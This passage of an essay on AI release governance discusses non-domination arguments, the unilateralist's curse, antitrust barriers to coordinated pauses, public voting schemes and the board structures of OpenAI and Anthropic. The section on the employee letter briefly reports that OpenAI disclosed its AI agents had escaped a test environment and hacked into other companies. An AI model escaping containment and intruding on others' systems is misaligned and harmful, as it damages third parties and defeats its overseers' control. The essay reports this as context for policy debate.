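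Critics can also object that the argument condemns every powerful firm. Supermarkets, banks and carmakers all make decisions that affect people who had no part in them, and if all of these count as domination, the term is not very informative. Republicans can answer that domination varies with how many options a power affects, how important those options are and how well other safeguards protect people. A supermarket that closes a branch inconveniences its customers, but most of them can shop elsewhere. Pettit objects most strongly to power over the basic liberties. A company's size is also not one of Marciniak's four conditions.

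The argument also applies to some firms outside AI. Maheshwari and Nyholm extend it to gas companies whose drilling exposed people in Groningen, in the Netherlands, to earthquakes and damage to their homes. Supporters of the argument can accept this, because few people think a gas company should decide alone how much of its neighbours' property to endanger.

### The case for leaving the decision to developers

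Developers have some right to use or sell a model they have spent their own money on, and publishing weights or research is in some ways like publishing a book. Civic republicans have particular reason to respect these claims, because speech and contract are among the basic liberties, and an official with unchecked power over releases would threaten them.

However, the right to own something, such as a lorry or a dog, does not normally include a right to endanger others with it. Pettit is also willing to assume that dominating a company matters only because of how it affects the individuals inside it. The developers' rights are therefore a good reason for outside control to follow known rules and allow appeals, but a much weaker reason to have no outside control.

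Developers' competence also matters. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, gives these reasons to trust developers: they know how they trained and tested the model, they see new dangers first, and they can stop a release before users would notice anything wrong. Wang runs a company and promotes a rival scheme, in which the organisation using an AI system has the final say over important actions taken with it. He complains that developers have "authority without consequence", since they do not bear the consequences of each use. Even so, he concludes that strong developer control is justified over whether to release a frontier model at all.

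Outsiders may well make worse release decisions than the developer would. Rost reports that the US Food and Drug Administration faced staff cuts of about 15% while more AI medical devices were awaiting review. Companies can also gain too much influence over the people meant to control them. Rost cites critics of the European code of practice for AI developers who complained that industry had better access to the drafting than civil society did. These problems are reasons to design a check carefully, and in some cases to prefer no check to a bad one.

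Delaying a model's release can also harm people. Lazar (2024) mentions in *Automatic Authorities* that language models might help people who cannot afford professional advice. If a regulator holds up such a model for a year, these people lose a year's help, and most of them will never know. They have no more control over the regulator's delay than hospital patients have over the developer's release. Anyone who argues that affected people should have control must therefore include them.

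### Using power for good ends, in the right way, by the right people

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, starts from the view that power is everywhere and not always bad. He focuses on power over other people, meaning the ability to change their prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. How serious this power is depends on how much it can do to each person, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people a single holder can affect. A small effect can be important if it reaches enough people. Someone who could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent might decide a close election.

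Lazar thinks any power some people hold over others faces three objections, whatever its purpose. It can reduce individual freedom, it puts people in unequal relations, and it can prevent a society from governing itself. Good results may outweigh these objections, but whoever holds the power must meet three standards to answer them fully, which Lazar calls "what", "how" and "who".

The "what" standard is that people should use power for justified ends. The "how" standard is that they must also follow proper procedures, which Lazar borrows from the rule of law. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike, explain themselves to those affected, allow challenges, and face review and possible dismissal if they persistently misbehave. The "who" standard is that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them.

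Lazar's example is smartphone contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities might have wanted apps that fed into their own tracing, which would have required a central record of whom people had met. Google and Apple, whose software runs nearly all phones, instead adopted a decentralised system that protected privacy better but could not support manual tracing. Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. He does not claim that the companies weighed privacy and health wrongly.

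In this example, Google and Apple were refusing to provide something. On Lazar's account, then, a company can lack proper authority even when it withholds a technology, a case that the argument from risk handles badly. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview can be judged in the same way. Its purpose was good, but an organisation left off the list had no independent body to appeal to, and the people who chose the recipients did not answer to the public whose software was at stake.

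Lazar's account does not perfectly fit release decisions. He is mainly concerned with companies that govern by setting and enforcing rules for large populations, as social media platforms do. He thinks the "how" and "who" standards matter most when the stakes are high and somebody is using power to govern. A release can have very high stakes, but it is closer to a single decision than to a system of rules. It is also unclear who has authority over a model that people will use worldwide, since each democratic government represents only its own citizens.

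Lazar thinks companies should consult the people their systems affect, but that consultation is not enough if the company still makes the final decision. He would prefer people to decide through democratic institutions.

### Rating the existing arrangements

Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, has tried to measure how far current arrangements meet standards like these. He applied six criteria from political theory:

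- legitimacy, which requires public reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept;
- accountability, which requires decision-makers to disclose what they do, defend it before an independent body and face consequences;
- corrigibility, the ability of outsiders to correct or halt the AI system;
- non-domination, the ability of affected people to challenge decisions effectively;
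- subsidiarity, which means placing authority at the lowest level that works;
- resilience, the ability to keep working when one part fails.

Rost rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing. He ordered them roughly by how far the AI systems surpass the people overseeing them. He included nuclear inspections because people often propose them as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
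|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA approval of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
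| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Voluntary laboratory commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The voluntary commitments are the pledges developers made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rost rated them as failing on legitimacy because the laboratories decide which risks to address, choose the tests and interpret the results without democratic authorisation. He rated them as failing on non-domination because he found no effective way for affected people to contest a deployment decision, which he calls domination in Pettit's precise sense. He rated medical devices much higher, mainly because the FDA can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

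These ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost says that another analyst could reasonably disagree, especially about cases near the line between adequate and strained. Six cases are too few to show what causes the failures. The most capable AI systems in his sample are governed by the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether governance fails because the systems are capable or because the rules are voluntary. If the voluntary commitments are excluded, the trend towards worse ratings for more capable systems largely disappears.

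At least one of Rost's ratings looks odd. He rates the UK institute, which tests frontier models but cannot block them, as failing on corrigibility, but rates the laboratories' own commitments as only strained because the laboratories can correct themselves. A republican theorist would give the laboratories no credit for that, and Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate their commitments as failing too. He also made his assessment before the American suspension in June and before the European Commission could impose fines, both of which give outsiders more power over developers.

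Rost's ratings apply a standard of non-domination taken from Pettit, so they cannot show that unilateral deployment is wrong. A rating of "failing" will not persuade a reader who rejects that standard. But a critic of republicanism could still accept Rost's evidence that people outside the laboratories had little or no control over releases.

### What follows if the argument succeeds

The argument that releasing a model alone is an exercise of arbitrary power is strongest for the open-weight release of a model with new and dangerous abilities, because the release puts bystanders at risk and nobody can reverse it. The argument is weak for a minor update that the developer can quickly withdraw. Where the argument holds, the people affected have a claim to some control over the release. It does not follow that the developer needs everyone's consent, which it could never get, or that the government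 should decide instead.

Republican theorists would also disagree about what form the control should take. An effective public rule could satisfy Lovett, but Pettit would want the people affected to share in directing the decision.

The people affected also don't all want the same thing. One patient may fear that a new model will help someone attack her hospital, while another may hope that it will help researchers find a treatment for her illness. Both have a claim to some control over the release, but they may well want opposite decisions.

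## Voting by the public, employees and rival developers

People with equal claims often settle disagreements by voting. The voters on an AI model's release might be the companies able to build a similar model, the staff of those companies, or the public. The argument for letting rival developers vote is a statistical one about what happens when any one of several people can act alone, and it has little to do with freedom.

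### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Nobody has to be selfish for this to happen. Each scientist honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, some of the estimates are too high, and the person with the highest one decides for everybody. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

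Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of a model, and that publishing them would do more harm than good. Each developer has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly judging the release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. If they had agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake for the weights to be published, which happens about 0.9% of the time. If publishing required all five to agree, the chance would be 0.001%.

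Requiring unanimous approval gives the most protection against harmful releases, but it also makes it more likely that a beneficial one will be blocked. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a beneficial release for a harmful one, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will block it.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
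| Any one developer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues regard the two errors as the same problem in opposite directions. Their example of the second is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others think would do good.

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error, so actors misjudge slightly harmful releases more often than enormously harmful ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single actor errs about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The curse is most likely to produce moderately harmful releases, because almost every actor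 will recognise a disastrous one.

Actors can reduce the effect of the unilateralist's curse by pooling their evidence, although some will probably still disagree. An actor who cannot talk to the others can allow for the curse by asking what the release would be worth if everybody else thought it harmful, since only then does its own decision matter. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the release's value is above zero, but the estimate should be above 0.54 with two actors and above 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all actors, including those who make this correction.

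Actors can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, because the most optimistic person would no longer be more likely than anyone else to make the decision. A majority vote is better, since one extreme estimate cannot determine the result. Scientists have restrained themselves collectively before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

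The most serious objection to voting is that it could have blocked beneficial unilateral acts in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than people whose unilateral acts did harm, such as the man who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

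The objection from history carries less weight for open-weight releases, because a developer can release a wrongly withheld model the next year but cannot recall weights once they are public. The unilateralist's curse is milder when developers keep the model on their own servers.

### Why rivals cannot simply hold a vote

The figures in the example depend on the developers making mistakes independently, but real developers read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose that 5% of the time, all five miss the danger because of a flaw in a shared test. Each developer also makes some mistakes of its own, so its total chance of error is still 10%. The curse becomes less severe, because errors tend to coincide and the chance that at least one developer releases the harmful model falls from 41% to about 28%. But voting also becomes less useful, because the chance that a majority approves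 the release rises from 0.9% to about 5%, and requiring unanimity barely lowers it.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but developers also have commercial motives. Companies that profit from releasing models may all be too optimistic, and voting will not remove a bias they share. They may also be too pessimistic about a newcomer's model, because keeping it off the market would benefit them.

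The choice of voters can also distort the result. A vote limited to developers able to release such a model leaves out the people most likely to object, such as those at a company that decided years ago that these models were too dangerous to build. A developer may also vote while intending to ignore the result if it loses. Bostrom and colleagues think the others might reasonably exclude such a developer, but excluding it does not stop it from releasing its model.

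American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among those kinds, and a binding vote by which five companies could keep a product off the market looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

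Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds that the legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
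- If they sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each makes a separate contract with the same outside auditor, they have a better defence, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If a law requires them to pause, obeying it does not violate the Sherman Act.

The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement. Companies also can't count on a court to accept safety as a defence. When an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on strangers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages if they are wrong.

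On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier model development until safety research caught up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. By September 21, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI faced a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs said the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

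AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the term "moat-digging" because he suspects that large companies want to combine regulation with an exemption to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said that the company needs no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

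Lehane's view is compatible with Felstead's, because exchanging information about dangers is legally much safer than agreeing when to release products. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The exemption would help developers pool their evidence but would not let them vote on a release.

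### Employees and "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, some employees of these companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help with what their employers cannot easily arrange among themselves. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

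The signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

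The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives a figure of 1,324 by August 2. This is a small share of the companies' staff. Estimates by Andrew Trask, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compare the early signatures with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

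| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz adds that well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff. Still, the letter was not a vote of the workforce. It was also hardly a case of workers confronting their managers, since Amodei signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The letter only offers advice to a government, so it does not bind deployment decisions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures, which seems likely given how many senior people signed.

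Employees have sometimes taken positions that their employers might not welcome. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Employees have leverage because they are hard to replace, as OpenAI's board discovered when most of the staff threatened to leave in 2023. But this leverage does not make them representative of the public. Many own shares in the company, and a patient whose hospital depends on vulnerable software has no more control over them than over their managers.

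### Who belongs in the electorate

If the objection to unilateral release is that affected people have no control over it, the obvious answer is to let them vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this possibility with an imagined initiative that two of the three people able to carry it out support, but that nearly all of the millions it would affect think is harmful. A majority vote among the three would lift the unilateralist's curse, but most readers will feel that the wrong people voted.

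A company could most easily hold a vote among its users, because it has their accounts, but many of the people at risk are not users. The developer's own country already has an electoral roll and a legislature, but a vote of Americans, for example, would leave out people at risk elsewhere, such as a patient in Lisbon. Archon Fung and Sean Gray describe how, because democracies are organised by territory, a decision can profoundly affect the interests of people who have no democratic way to influence it. They explore an alternative called the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.

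The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision leads to something close to a worldwide electorate. Nobody can list the people a decision affects until they know what the decision is. If a developer withholds a model, for example, the people it might have endangered are unharmed, and those it might have helped go without. Because the result of the vote determines who is affected, it can't also be used to decide who votes. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which could be almost anyone for a powerful model with public weights.

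There is no register of the people a deployment would affect, and no authority that could organise a poll of them. Even if there were, it is not clear that everyone's vote should count equally. If people get a vote because they have something at stake, a hospital patient might seem to deserve more say than someone with only a slight interest. But somebody would have to measure each person's stake, and would then have a great deal of power over the result.

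Goodin recognises that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, and considers second-best solutions such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or requiring the group to compensate them. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he also argues for limits on what people vote about, even in an ideal world where everyone could vote. A small sample of the world's population is more practical than a register of every voter, and most of the recent experiments have used something like such a sample.

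### How much authority companies have handed over

Companies often describe public consultation as democratic, and it helps to have a way of telling how much power the public gets. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale called the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how far authority over a particular kind of decision has moved from an organisation to a democratic process:

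- **Level 0:** the organisation decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process informs the decision, but the organisation chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the result is binding, provided it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
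- **Level 4:** a stated event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, automatically starts a binding process.
- **Level 5:** the democratic system also decides when and how to hold such processes.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues mention a developer that puts releases at level 2 and the rules for its model's behaviour at level 4. At level 2 the public could propose stopping a release, but it would have a binding veto only from level 3. They do not assume that higher levels are always better, because a badly informed or unrepresentative process becomes more dangerous when its results are binding. They would therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result.

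Facebook once promised its users a good deal of power. After protests about its terms of service in 2009, it let them vote on a new version, which included an undertaking to hold a vote on any later change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part. Facebook's own counts show how far turnout fell short:

| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate number of users | Turnout | Outcome |
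|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms | 666,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 74% in favour; Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012, new privacy policy | 343,000 | 900 million | 0.04% | 87% against; Facebook adopted it |
| December 2012, ending the votes | 669,000 | 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% against; Facebook ended them |

This was close to level 4 on paper, because enough comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but it was level 1 in practice. By the end, the 30% condition required about 300 million votes, roughly twice as many as Americans have ever cast in a presidential election. The votes concerned the site's terms and privacy policies, so they are only a distant precedent for AI releases, but they show that a company can promise a binding vote and set a turnout condition too high to be met.

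AI developers have been more careful about what they promise. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow, but said in advance that the experiments would not be binding. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. A roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the principles and trained a research model on them. Anthropic later used one of the clauses in training a model that it deployed. The exercise is arguably at level 1, since Anthropic decided what to do with the results.

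In 2023, Meta's Community Forum on generative AI brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should respond. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others, and neither company was bound by the results of its consultation.

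All four of these exercises concerned how models behave, and none let the public decide whether to release one. The companies had good practical reasons for this, since people don't need secret information to say how a chatbot should discuss politics, and a developer can change a chatbot's manner after release. But the choice also let the companies keep full control over when they could start selling a product. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing authority can harm a company less than regulation or a loss of public trust, but Facebook evidently disagreed once its users began voting against it.

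### Could the public decide well?

Most people know little about AI, and a majority vote does not always correct for ignorance. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a large group will probably choose correctly between two options if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each voter is instead wrong 60% of the time, adding more such voters makes the decision worse. A majority vote among five of them is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

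The usual reply is to choose a smaller group at random and give its members time to learn. In the processes that Ovadya and colleagues favour, a representative panel receives a defined question, hears from experts with different views, and deliberates before it decides. Random selection also reduces the turnout problem that defeated Facebook's users, because nobody has to persuade hundreds of millions of people to vote. But people can still decline an invitation, and those who accept may be more interested in technology, or more worried about it, than those who decline.

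Because a panel is small, a developer could show it information that would be unsafe to publish. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, voters need to know how well it does so, but publishing the details might help an attacker. Twenty or a hundred people could examine the evidence in confidence, as jurors sometimes do. The rest of the public would then have to trust the panel without seeing the evidence.

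Manipulation is harder to prevent. A developer that pays for a panel may also choose the question, the experts and the timing, and it usually knows far more about the model than anyone who could contradict it. Asking whether to release a model "with strong safeguards" will get a different answer from asking whether to release one that outsiders have repeatedly tricked into misbehaving. An independent organiser can help, especially if the developer's critics can also brief the panel. The organiser would need secure funding, because relying on the developer for its next contract would give it a reason to please the developer.

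Delay may be the strongest objection to voting on individual releases. A panel needs weeks to meet and learn, and developers release new models every few months. If the panel took three months to consider each one, a rival could overtake the developer that had agreed to wait, and people who needed a harmless improvement would also have to wait. Delay is a bigger problem in emergencies, because a developer that discovers its model is helping criminals must be able to withdraw it the same day.

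The public could instead vote on standing rules rather than on each release. A panel might decide that no developer should publish the weights of a model that gives substantial help with attacks on hospitals, and that rule could apply for two years before another panel reviewed it. Each release would then need only a test, and an emergency withdrawal would need no vote. People would also know the rule in advance. But somebody must still decide whether a particular model gives "substantial help", and a developer eager to publish is likely to interpret those words in its own favor.

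## Company boards, trusts and oversight boards

A developer's own board of directors is best placed to apply the rules for a release before it happens, because executives run an American company under the board's authority.

A board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It can also require managers to get its approval for certain decisions, such as buying another company or releasing a powerful model. But directors cannot stop a release they don't know about. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of the launch from Twitter.

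The law and the company's charter give a board these powers, but they may be of little use if staff and investors both oppose the directors. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed to reinstate him within five days under pressure from staff and investors.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board looked as well protected from investors as any in the industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and when it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control. Investors accepted a cap on their returns and no say in choosing directors. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

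On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost the chair and resigned from the company the same day. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had almost no warning.

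Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined.

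The directors still had the legal power to refuse. According to the New York Times, Toner told executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had left, they would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

The episode is weaker evidence about how boards control releases than it might seem. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. The directors had also given the staff very little explanation, and a board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept more of the staff's support.

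### OpenAI's restructuring and its safety committee

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charitable assets and could have sued to block the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28, when both attorneys general agreed not to object. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and gave about 26% of the company to the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and about 27% to Microsoft.

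The attorneys general set conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
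- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks by measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Few other bodies inside a developer have a full veto in writing.

It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its veto. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. There is no public evidence that it stopped one in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had no reason to, obtained changes privately, as a good internal check often would, or was reluctant to confront the company.

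The conditions are nevertheless an improvement on the 2023 arrangements because officials outside OpenAI can enforce them. Their main weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and structured their own company differently. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside those of stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, identifies these other interests as those of people materially affected by its conduct and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*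 (2026) rated this duty as more significant than OpenAI's foundation. On safety questions, however, OpenAI's conditions are stricter on paper because its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's must balance them against the other interests.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. The trust's power comes from a single special share, one of five classes in the prospectus:

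| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
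| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Only Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares carry a financial stake in the company. Anthropic sold Class A shares to the public when it listed on November 19, 2026, and raised $81 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

A single resignation can end the trust's majority on the board. Anthropic announced on April 14 that the trust's appointees had become a majority, according to a statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. One of the four appointees resigned in May. In October, the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had still not replaced him, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter allowed the chief executive, Amodei, to break a tie if he had no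 conflict of interest. For more than four months, he and the stockholders' directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors on a release.

Anthropic picked the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat. The four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them became known for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given its membership.

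### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required share of votes would rise as the trust gained more board seats. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement but did not publish the percentages. Loops found no such override in the pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was also unpublished. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also criticized this secrecy a few days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

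Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how much stock each has pledged to charity. This makes it harder for an outside investor to buy enough shares to get rid of the trust. But the trustees then depend on the tolerance of the people whose decisions they are meant to check. If nearly all the staff backed the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, the trust could lose a dispute under its own rules.

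The trust cannot stop a release directly, even if no one overrules it. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would overrule the executives.

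Replacing directors takes time, so the trustees would need early notice of the release. Loops reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. Publishing a model's weights might count as a transfer, but selling access through an interface probably would not.

Anthropic's directors are closer to deployment decisions than its trust is. The board has a safety and risk committee, the kind of body that the White House Accord of September 2026 calls for. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both, and if it ever affects a release, it will probably do so through them.

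### Control through voting shares

Founders often keep control of a listed company by giving themselves shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

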